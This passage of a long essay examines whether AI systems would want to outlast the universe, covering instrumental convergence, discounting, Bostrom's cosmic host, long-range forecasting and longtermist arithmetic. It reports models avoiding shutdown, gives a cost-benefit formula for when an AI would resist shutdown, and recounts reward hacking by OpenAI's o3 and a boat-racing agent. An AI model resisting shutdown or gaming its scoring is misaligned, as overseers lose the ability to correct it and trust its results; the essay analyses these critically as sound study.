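where P_A(W) is the probability that W happens if Sia does A. The draw favours no outcome over any other, and the number for one outcome carries no information about the number for another. Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. In a one-off choice between carrying on and shutting down, the odds are even.

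With three or more options, a bias appears. Suppose that all the numbers come from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of EU(A) is then

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The square root equals 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/10 for an act with a hundred equally likely outcomes. Averaging over many outcomes cancels the highs against the lows, so a very uncertain act is seldom the best or worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also found biases towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

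Gallow doesn't discuss the end of the universe, but the biases would count against starting a universe that nobody can see into, because that leaves almost everything to chance. They would favour a reliable way to go on living in this one, since it would allow more choices later. These are only leanings, though. Among three options, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

The weakness of this model is that nobody intends to build an AI with random desires. Gallow assumes them for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's case for expecting disaster relies on the claim that we can infer little about a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence. But developers train AI systems to complete tasks, which a system can't do once it stops running. The goals people choose may therefore favour survival more strongly than random ones would.

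But the goals people choose also tend to end. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving its own mind would just delay the milk. It has a reason to avoid shutdown on the way back from the shop, but only until the milk arrives.

### Goals that end, fade or stay in one place

An AI's goal can sound limited without limiting how much the AI does. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but if counting had no downside and the AI had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop. Such an AI might well want to outlast the stars to keep counting. A small penalty for using time or energy would end the counting, so a designer who wanted a limited AI would have to limit its effort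 as well as the number of paperclips.

An AI may also care less about later years than earlier ones, which economists call discounting. Suppose that it values each year 1% less than the year before. The weight it gives to the thousandth year is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

The weights of all future years add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an endless life is worth no more to this AI than a hundred years at full value. Everything after the first thousand years is worth about a day and a half. After a billion years, the weight of a single year is a decimal point followed by more than four million zeros, and no reward that fits inside the observable universe could make up for that. For the year 10¹⁰⁰ to matter noticeably, the discount would have to be no more than about one part in 10¹⁰⁰ per year, which is effectively zero.

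An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would not wait the 1.4 trillion years that Sandberg and colleagues described for the universe to cool. It would wait at most about 6,900 years, even if each joule it saved could do 10³⁰ times as much computing at the end.

However, discounting doesn't give the AI a date on which to stop. Bostrom pointed out that a steady discount shrinks the drawbacks of a future act as much as its benefits. If sending out one more space probe is worthwhile now, then a plan to send one in a hundred million years is worthwhile too, even though its benefits and drawbacks both look tiny today. The same goes for staying alive, since in a billion years the next century will matter to the AI as much as this one does now. It could go on living a century at a time and still be there when the stars went out, without ever having made a sacrifice or saved anything for that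 time.

Other goals are limited in space. Bostrom argued that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to collect resources from the rest of the cosmos, which it could use to work out better uses for the planet and build stronger defences around it. A narrow goal therefore does not guarantee modest behaviour. But this AI would gain nothing from starting a new universe, since its planet would still be in the old one.

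An AI that judges its acts by their effects on all of reality, however, would have to count everything in a universe it made among those effects. Many simple goals apply to all of reality in this way. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, would have to consider whether a new universe would contain any, and an AI that wants as little suffering as possible would have a reason not to make new universes. A goal confined to our universe gives no reason to make another or to avoid making one. The same is true of a goal confined to part of our universe, such as keeping a particular state dominant in the galaxy, unless the AI decided that counterparts of that state in other universes also counted.

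Even if the paperclip-maker considered making a new universe, it might well not make one. It couldn't send instructions or look inside, so it would have to believe that the physical constants it had chosen would lead to paperclips without any help. If infinitely many universes already exist, it is also unclear whether adding one increases the total of anything.

Instrumental convergence implies that survival is useful to an AI for as long as surviving can still advance its goal. How long that is depends on details of the goal that designers may not have considered, such as whether it discounts the future. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't settle whether an AI would want to outlast the universe.

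### What current models show

All this assumes an AI with a stable goal, and there is little evidence that current models have one. Developers have seen models act to avoid shutdown. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites "shutdown-avoidant behaviors" as part of the reason for its policy on retiring old models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly, and to interview each one about its preferences before retiring it.

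It is hard to tell why a model avoids shutdown. It may want to go on existing, be trying to finish a task, or be copying the machines in stories it learned from. A model that only wanted to finish its task should accept shutdown once the task was done, and a model that was copying stories should behave differently when the situation no longer resembled one. Even if a model resisted every time, that would show only that it preferred running to stopping, and it might not care about anything beyond the next hour.

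*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 experiment, bears more directly on whether models have lasting priorities. (ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that distant agents who reason alike can cooperate without communicating. ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The experiment used 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each one, a model had to prioritise human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or whatever norms advanced civilisations elsewhere in the cosmos might share. The models answered once without special instructions, and again after reading a long "constitution" written on the assumption that such norms were 90% likely to exist. A model with no priorities of its own should have followed the constitution.

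Some models hardly changed their answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chose the cosmic answer only 3 percentage points more often than before. Among the leading closed models, Google's Gemini models changed the most, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 18% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 put human welfare first 18 points less often, but it mostly switched to reducing suffering (up 15 points) rather than to cosmic norms (up 4).

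These leanings seem to last only as long as a given version of the model. Without any constitution, Opus 4.6 chose human welfare about 20 points less often than Opus 4.5. In March 2026, Google retired the version of Gemini 3 Pro used in the experiment, and its successor responded less to the same constitution. Priorities that change from one release to the next are a poor guide to what an AI would want in the far future.

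It is also unclear whether the models were reasoning or just reacting to cosmic vocabulary. One check used a constitution that never mentioned aliens or simulated worlds and kept only the instruction to choose as if setting a policy for every similar agent. Gemini 3 Pro moved even further towards the cosmic answers, by 25 points, so the vocabulary can't have been the whole explanation. But the new constitution also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could account for some of the difference. Most of the results come from only three runs. They are also answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary worlds, and a model can answer these consistently without pursuing any goal.

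### A billion years or a trillion

Suppose that two AIs differ only in how long they want to run. One wants a billion years and the other a trillion, and each values every year of running equally. An operator is about to switch them off. Resisting would cost the equivalent of c years and would increase the chance of a full life of H years by q. Resisting is worthwhile for the AI if

qH > c.

Suppose c is one year and q is one in a thousand. The first AI compares a gain of a million years with a loss of one, and the second compares a gain of a billion years with the same loss, so both resist. With c still at one year, they would behave differently only if q were between one in a trillion and one in a billion, and no safety test can measure odds that small. They would also be equally patient, because waiting ten years for a better opportunity uses up a hundred-millionth of the first AI's life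 and even less of the second's.

Even if a developer could tell which of the two AIs was in the laboratory, they would therefore have no reason to test or train it differently this decade. They need to know whether the AI accepts correction and shutdown, and they can study that without any view about heat death.

The difference between a short horizon and a long one does matter. An AI whose goal ends with an errand has perhaps an hour of value to protect, so it would be foolish to give up a year's worth to resist shutdown. The AI with the 1% discount has the equivalent of a hundred years to protect. It would give up that year's worth if resisting had a one-in-ten chance of working, but would accept shutdown if the chance were one in a thousand. Testers could check whether a model plans over hours or decades, and designers could favor tasks with a definite end.

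The cosmic horizon might still matter to an AI that acted on extremely small probabilities, since a longer future would make it willing to accept worse odds. It might also matter if the first powerful AI's goals became permanent. Some feature of the universe might also change which kind of AI people should build, even if it didn't change how they test it.

### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) proposes a feature of this kind. The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, possibly including other universes. Bostrom thinks one probably exists, because there are several ways it could. Our world might be a simulation that somebody is running. The universe might be infinite, or one of many, and contain countless advanced civilisations. The host might also be a god, or a superintelligence that humans have yet to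 build.

Such beings might have norms. They could agree on them directly, or each could predict what the others would do and adjust its behaviour to fit. Bostrom argues that people would have prudential and perhaps also moral reasons to respect these norms, and should therefore build a superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates, respects the host's interests and doesn't insist on its own way. This is almost the opposite of an AI determined to outlast the universe. In the extreme case, it would shut itself down if it judged that the host would prefer it not to exist.

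Some of this advice is good whether or not there is a host. Bostrom suggests that the host would prefer an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy. He gives human values as an example, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI whose satisfaction increased in proportion to its resources would value the two equally. People also have good reason to prefer the easily satisfied AI, because it has less to gain from a gamble against them.

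His advice on timing could change a decision made today. He tentatively suggests that the host would dislike delays that raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares a leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety measures with a six-month worldwide moratorium won by opponents of AI. The developer's pause would end when competitors caught up, but support for the moratorium might grow stronger while it lasted. He thinks the host would therefore have more reason to object to the moratorium.

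The obvious objection is that nobody can test any of this. If a simulator chose never to interfere, we couldn't tell that it existed, and a civilisation beyond our cosmic horizon can't send us evidence of itself. The proposal also requires much more than the host's existence. The host's members would have to agree on something, care about places they don't control, and have norms that people have reason to follow, and an AI would have to be able to discover those norms. If each of these five claims, including the host's existence, had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Those odds are invented, but they show that the proposal could be unlikely to hold even if a host probably exists.

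Bostrom accepts that people know very little about what the norms require, and his draft doesn't claim to cover every relevant consideration. He answers that a superintelligence would be much better at working them out. Even if he is right, nobody could check its conclusions. An AI could do something terrible and say that the host required it, and people who had built it to defer to the host would have no good way to argue. In the conversations that accompanied the 2026 experiment, Gemini raised the related worry that an attacker could take advantage of such deference, and called this the "False God Exploit".

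How much work the proposal leaves for designers depends on why an AI should follow the norms. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow them on their own if the reasons are prudential. If the reasons are moral, the AI may need to care about morality for its own sake, and giving an AI the right motives is already the central problem of alignment. The advice on timing is the part that would change what people do, and it depends on a guess about the desires of beings that nobody has observed.

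## How far such speculation can be trusted

The statement that an AI could start a new universe can mean four things: that no known law of physics forbids it, that somebody could build the equipment, that some AI would want to use it, or that one eventually will. People who write about the far future often start with evidence that physics allows something and end by assuming it will happen.

### Four claims and their evidence

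Claims that physics allows something rest on calculations, such as one in which a magnetic monopole inflates into a new universe. Such claims are easy to make where the physics is incomplete. Nobody has a tested quantum theory of gravity, so nobody knows what it would rule out, and some schemes count as "not forbidden" only for that reason. New measurements can also overturn such claims, as happened to Dyson's and Tipler's plans when the universe's expansion was found to be accelerating.

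To show that the equipment could be built, an engineer would need a design that specifies materials, an energy source and an allowance for errors. The monopole scheme requires a particle that nobody has detected, so engineers don't yet have the material to design with.

Whether an AI would want to outlive the universe depends on its goals, which physicists can't predict. An AI that wrongly believed it could escape heat death might use a galaxy's resources looking for a way, so the desire could do harm even if escape is impossible.

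The prediction that an AI will start a universe depends on all of this. The AI must also exist when the time comes, no rival can have stopped it, and it must have no better use for the resources.

*Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* separates Vidal's ideas in a similar way. Vidal hoped to explain why the physical constants suit life, to give intelligence an important role in the cosmos, and to offer a way out of a dying universe. Any one of these could fail even if the others succeeded. For example, proving that somebody chose our universe's constants wouldn't show that anyone could leave it.

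### Reasoning from physical law

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, developed a method he called exploratory engineering for working out what future technology could do. *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his description of its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010), an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could make, whereas an ordinary engineer's design leads to a product.

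Drexler's favourite example is the rocket. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out more than a century ago how much speed a rocket can gain by burning its fuel:

v = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at take-off and m₁ is its mass when the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, m₀/m₁ has to be about 23, so fuel makes up 96% of the take-off mass. That leaves 4% for the tanks, the engines and everything else, which is very little for one rocket but manageable for several stages that drop away as they empty.

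Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains that early twentieth-century engineers lacked the metalworking skills to build large aerospace vehicles, but could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit, and they were right.

With this method, the engineer only needs to find one design that is simple to analyse and has margins wide enough to cover the errors in the analysis, rather than predict how every possible machine would behave. Farnam Street quotes Drexler as saying that a scientist with imprecise knowledge tries to improve it, while an engineer routinely accepts it and allows for the error.

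Exploratory engineering can't be used to predict who will build a machine, or when. Nobody could have worked out from Tsiolkovsky's equation that the first satellite would go up in 1957, on a rocket that the Soviet Union had developed to carry nuclear warheads. The method also doesn't show how to get from today's tools to the ones a design needs. This gap matters in molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's main subject. Nobody has yet built the molecular factories described in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, found no obvious errors in the book and no obvious conflict with physical law, but he still saw serious difficulties.

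Supporters of Drexler replied to critics that molecular machines must be possible because living cells are full of them. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, one speaker accepted that biology was a "tremendous existence proof" of nanotechnology in general but asked whether it proved that Drexler's version was feasible (Moriarty, 2005). The same question applies to universe engineering, because the Big Bang shows that universes like ours can begin but not that anyone can start one.

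The method is most reliable for the computing limits discussed earlier. Landauer's limit follows from well-tested thermodynamics, so an estimate of how many bits a civilisation could erase with a given amount of energy is good exploratory engineering, if the forecast of the universe's expansion is right. The method is much less reliable for a laboratory universe, because the calculation depends on conditions near the Planck scale. Nobody knows how wrong the theory might be there, or therefore how wide the safety margin should be. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, a supporter of Drexler's method, joked in *Theoretical Applied Science* that Pascal's wager would look much better if he could read the blueprints and spreadsheets for Heaven. Universe engineering also lacks blueprints, since all it has so far is a few equations.

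### Multiplying guesses

In a foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared looking far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". The probability that every step in such reasoning is true is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it, so each added step lowers the total unless it is certain given those steps.

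Suppose that an AI will send some part of itself into a new universe only if all of these are true:

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. It, or a successor, lasts long enough to make the attempt.
3. The complete laws of physics allow someone to start a universe.
4. The AI can get the materials and energy.
5. Enough information can get across to count as survival.
6. The AI wants this more than anything else it could do with the resources.

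If each condition has an even chance, given that the ones above it hold, the chance of all six is

0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

If each has a 10% chance, the result is

0.1⁶ = 1/1,000,000.

Neither number is an estimate. Changing the guess from 10% to 50% makes the answer 15,625 times larger, and nobody has good grounds for choosing between those guesses on questions such as what quantum gravity allows.

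Some of the conditions are also harder to meet than they look, because they contain many others. To last a long time, for example, a civilisation has to survive every year. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, which becomes a 63.4% risk over a century. By the same calculation, an even chance of lasting the 1.4 trillion years that Sandberg and colleagues considered would require a steady risk of destruction of no more than about one in two trillion per year. Spreading to other stars might lower the risk, but it would not protect the civilisation from vacuum decay.

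Multiplying guesses can also make something look far too unlikely. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones too, so his chance at each stage should have risen once he had passed the one before.

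The conditions for universe engineering may be linked in the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future is generous, meaning that physics is permissive and AI is enormously capable, and that each condition then has a 90% chance. Otherwise, each has a chance of only about 1.1%. Taken alone, each condition still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance of all six is now

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.011⁶ ≈ 5.3%,

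which is more than 50,000 times the one in a million that comes from treating them as unrelated. The mistake is to ask how likely each condition is on its own and then multiply the answers.

There may also be several ways to survive. Go back to even chances, and suppose that there are three unrelated methods. All of them need a superintelligence that lasts long enough and wants to escape, which has a chance of 0.5³ = 12.5%. Each method then needs the physics, the materials and the transfer of information to work out, which is another 12.5%. The chance that at least one method succeeds is

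0.125 × (1 − 0.875³) ≈ 4.1%,

compared with 1.6% for one method. Even a hundred methods couldn't raise it above 12.5%, because no method helps if the AI doesn't exist or doesn't want to escape. A long list of ideas like Turchin's therefore raises the odds only up to the limit that their shared conditions set.

Forecasters can also agree on a combined probability while disagreeing sharply about the estimates behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gave North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it did. Another forecaster swapped the two numbers. Both put the chance that North Korea would survive and get nuclear weapons at 18%. For a scenario as uncertain as universe engineering, the separate estimates are more useful than the combined one because people can argue about them one at a time.

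### How well people forecast decades ahead

The study by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few that compare precise long-range forecasts with what happened. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of a list of countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also estimated the chance that various national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

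The study scored each forecast with the Brier score, (f − x)². Here f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The average scores were:

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
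| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base rate rule gives every country the same probability, the share of cases in which a change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the rule takes some skill. The nuclear specialists beat it easily over both 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Border specialists did no better than anyone else, and everyone's border forecasts were much worse at 25 years than at 10.

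These results show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the questions as easy ones from a calm period of history. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, also attributes the high scores to both easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

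The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear specialists said 11% on average and the others said 18%. For the next 100 years, the estimates were 40% and 42%, so the two groups nearly agreed. No such attack had taken place by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but a single run of history can't show whether they were right. The true risk could have been 5% a year, and the world got lucky, or it could have been a billion times smaller. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, which discusses the early results of another tournament, compares long-range forecasts to opinion polls, and that comparison fits the 100-year estimates well.

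Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reported on a review he commissioned of three writers who made bold predictions about technology. The research firm Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous predictions, Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%), Clarke 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32%). In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

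Karnofsky thought this record was fine, though he admitted there was no clear standard for a good one. How impressive it is to get half of one's predictions right depends on how surprising they were. When Arb's scorers looked only at difficult predictions, Asimov still got 10 of 21 right, but Heinlein got 1 of 17. Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so a good record for futurists would help his case.

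Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict. He graded the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were clear enough and old enough to judge. He judged 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions accurate, while admirers had claimed 86% for the same list. Michio Kaku scored 3% in the part of his book that Luu read, and Patrick Dixon scored 10%.

Some of the gap comes from how people count true predictions. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions on a scale from true to false, and Karnofsky concluded that 12% were true. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* points out that 12% is the share of all individual ratings that said "true". Averaging the ratings for each prediction gives only 3 true predictions out of 105. Many predictions are also too vague to score, a problem that Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, considers worse for long-range forecasts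 than for short-range ones.

Luu's account of why the futurists failed is more useful here than his percentages. The worst applied one or two big ideas to every subject while knowing little about any subject. Several thought computers could fix everything, so they predicted a solution to any problem they could imagine. The last row of Turchin's table, which leaves the problem of the end of the universe to a superintelligent AI, has this weakness. Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of their field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. But Luu picked these people from memory, and most of Yegge's predictions covered only the next five to ten years.

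None of these reviews tests a forecast that reaches beyond decades. The 1.4 trillion years in the aestivation hypothesis are 28 billion times as long as 50 years, which is too far to extrapolate any trend in forecasting scores. Physicists can predict some things over billions of years, such as when the Sun will run out of fuel, because few causes are involved and the laws don't change. But predicting what an AI will do with the Sun requires predicting its choices, and if an AI could rearrange stars, the astronomical predictions would depend on those choices too.

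### When an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a habit in writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. An author begins by saying that if some technology ever became possible, it would raise a serious problem, but soon drops the "if" and asks what society should do about the problem now. Nordmann thought this wasteful, because people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and giving it to incredible futures leaves less for the technologies that laboratories are already developing.

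Turchin's case for urgency assumes that humanity will send out self-copying probes within a few hundred years and that nobody will be able to reprogram them. Neither assumption is settled, so his conclusion is uncertain too.

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that ruling out speculative subjects wouldn't stop people from wasting their concern, since they can also waste it on matters that are certain to arise but hardly important. Thinking about remote possibilities can also help people work out what kind of future they want, and so which research to support.

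She is right that an unlikely scenario can still deserve some thought, though how much weight to give a very small probability is a separate problem. Her point about choosing research is strongest when someone faces a choice, as governments did in 2008 when deciding which nanotechnology projects to fund. No one today is deciding whether to build a universe. Her reply also leaves part of Nordmann's objection unanswered, because dropping an "if" is a mistake however much attention people have to spare. Turchin could avoid that mistake by keeping the conditions in his conclusion: designers should care how an AI's goals treat the end of the universe if those goals will be permanent and if physics allows a choice.

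Grba (2025) goes much further in *Insidious Imaginaries*, arguing that ideas such as superintelligence are vague enough to allow almost any claim, and that scholars of existential risk neglect well-documented dangers in favour of AI. He sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses Omohundro's argument, in which the chess robot needs no purpose beyond winning at chess. But Grba's complaint about vagueness is a fair criticism of many far-future scenarios, which give the AI whatever abilities the story requires.

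### Early predictions about AI

Defenders of speculation can answer that people once dismissed the dangers of AI in much the same way. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some early warnings have since held up well, so perhaps people are also too quick to dismiss warnings about the end of the universe.

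Reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is the best example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore switches off its own vision. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

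The behaviour didn't go away as AI systems became more capable. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had been given the task of writing a faster program. Instead, the model found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. The 2016 warning was therefore right about the mechanism and about its importance beyond toy examples. But the warning wasn't pure speculation, because simpler programs had already exploited badly written objectives.

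The record on shutdown is less clear. Models have tried to avoid being switched off, as Omohundro predicted in 2007, but nobody has yet shown that they do it for the reason he gave.

Another early prediction looks wrong so far. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one small project might build an AI that improved itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Progress has come over many years from large companies with enormous computing budgets, and their rivals have usually stayed close. The prediction had no date, so it could still come true.

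Three predictions picked with hindsight can't show how often such predictions come true. Luu complains that futurists win their reputations by making many predictions and counting only the hits, and a list of early AI warnings that came true would have the same fault. The cases do show why some predictions were easier to check than others. Researchers could look for reward hacking in a video game years before anyone had a powerful AI, and they could run the game as often as they liked. If systems had earned high scores only by doing what their designers meant, everyone could have seen that the prediction was wrong. Yudkowsky's prediction about self-improvement couldn't be tested early on a small scale, so a failure to see self-improvement in weak systems was little evidence against it.

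Researchers can also test parts of the far-future scenarios now. Astronomers can measure whether dark energy is changing, and mathematicians can look for gaps in the theorem that blocks the creation of universes in a laboratory. AI researchers could study the choice Turchin describes on a small scale by putting an AI agent in a simulated world that is running out of energy, to see whether it spends the energy on its task or hoards it for a possible escape. If it kept hoarding after learning that the simulation had no exit, its developers would have a reason to change its training immediately.

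## The argument from the size of the stakes

A scenario can be very unlikely and still deserve attention if enough depends on it. Most of the case for worrying about the end of the universe takes this form:

1. The far future could contain vastly more value than the present.
2. Surviving the end of the universe would multiply that value, perhaps without limit.
3. Value matters equally whenever it occurs.
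4. So even remote survival scenarios deserve concern now.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that people should act on a tiny chance of a huge gain and that something done today could affect the outcome. Someone could accept both assumptions and still reject the argument, because each of its three premises has serious critics.

### How many lives the future could hold

Many of the enormous numbers in this debate go back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that our descendants settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might carry out 10⁴² operations per second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and assumed that a simulated mind could have the same experiences as a biological one. The number of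 minds the supercluster could run at once is then

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate that leaves out simulated minds and assumes 10¹⁰ biological people around each star. By that estimate, each second of delay means about 10¹⁴ fewer lives.

Bostrom thought that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should care far more about safety than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of their resources, while extinction wastes all of them. If space settlement would last more than a billion years, lowering the risk of never achieving it by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the Effective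 Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, people now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom was writing about the loss from delay.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defended a stronger version, on which far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They used six scenarios from Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*:

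| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends on how likely each scenario is, but the largest scenarios contribute the most to it. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to that number. Greaves and MacAskill concluded that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, and they also tested their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure doesn't depend on leaving Earth, since a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years Earth stays habitable is enough to reach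 it, according to Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

They then compared spending on malaria bednets with spending on AI safety. Bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives if the future holds 10²⁴ people, or 100 lives if it holds 10¹⁴. They admit that no hard evidence supports the assumptions.

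On these assumptions, AI safety work does more expected good than bednets even if nobody ever leaves Earth, so the case for strong longtermism doesn't require anyone to survive heat death. The longest future Greaves and MacAskill consider ends with the last ordinary stars, in about ten trillion years. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also point out that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices. A strong longtermist can therefore consistently think that the end of the universe isn't worth anyone's time today.

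But if the largest scenario with any chance of happening dominates the expected total, it is hard to find a principled place to stop considering larger ones. A one-in-10⁵⁰ chance of a future with 10¹⁰⁰ lives adds 10⁵⁰ expected lives, more than a Milky Way full of digital minds would add if it were certain. Greaves and MacAskill also used the lower figures because they share some of the unease about letting the argument depend on tiny chances of speculative futures.

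### A long future or a very long one

Turchin described the choice between accepting the universe's end and betting on escape as one between a long future and a very long one. Putting off the decision until people understand cosmology would lose resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. If learning how the universe will end took billions of years, far fewer galaxies would still be within reach.

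The value of escaping depends on what comes after it. Turchin says that surviving this universe is only a step towards immortality, since the next universe may end too. The bet described earlier uses up half the resources, so it is worthwhile only if pW > V/2, where p is the chance of success, W is the value of success and V is the value of accepting the end. If success yields one more universe as good as this one, W equals V and p must be more than 50%. If it yields ten such universes, p only has to be more than 5%.

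Even a civilisation that kept trying to escape might not gain an unlimited amount. Suppose that each escape succeeds with probability s and leads to one new universe. The expected number of further universes is

s + s² + s³ + … = s/(1 − s).

If a civilisation has a 90% chance of escaping to a new universe each time it tries, it will make an average of nine successful escapes before it fails. That average is finite unless the chance of failure shrinks fast enough from one escape to the next, or the civilisation can copy itself into several universes at once.

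### Adding to an infinity

An infinite payoff makes escape harder to compare with the alternatives, rather than settling the matter in its favour. A future with one unit of happiness in every century, forever, has an infinite total, and so does a future with two units in every century. We can't rank one above the other by ordinary addition. One possible fix is to compare the running totals, since the second future is ahead at every date.

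This repair doesn't work for separate universes, which have no shared timeline and so no natural order for counting their inhabitants. Suppose there are infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones, all equally intense. If we count one happy life for every miserable one, the running total stays close to zero, but if we count two happy lives for every miserable one, it grows forever, even though both orders eventually include everybody.

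On his website, Reducing Suffering, the essayist Brian Tomasik asks whether making a universe matters if infinitely many already exist. He quotes a reply from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, who argues that there will then be infinite happiness and infinite suffering whatever anyone does. People might change only the measure, which is the relative weight of different outcomes within the whole. Physicists don't agree on how to define it. Under several proposed definitions, making universes wouldn't change the measure, or other actions could change it more.

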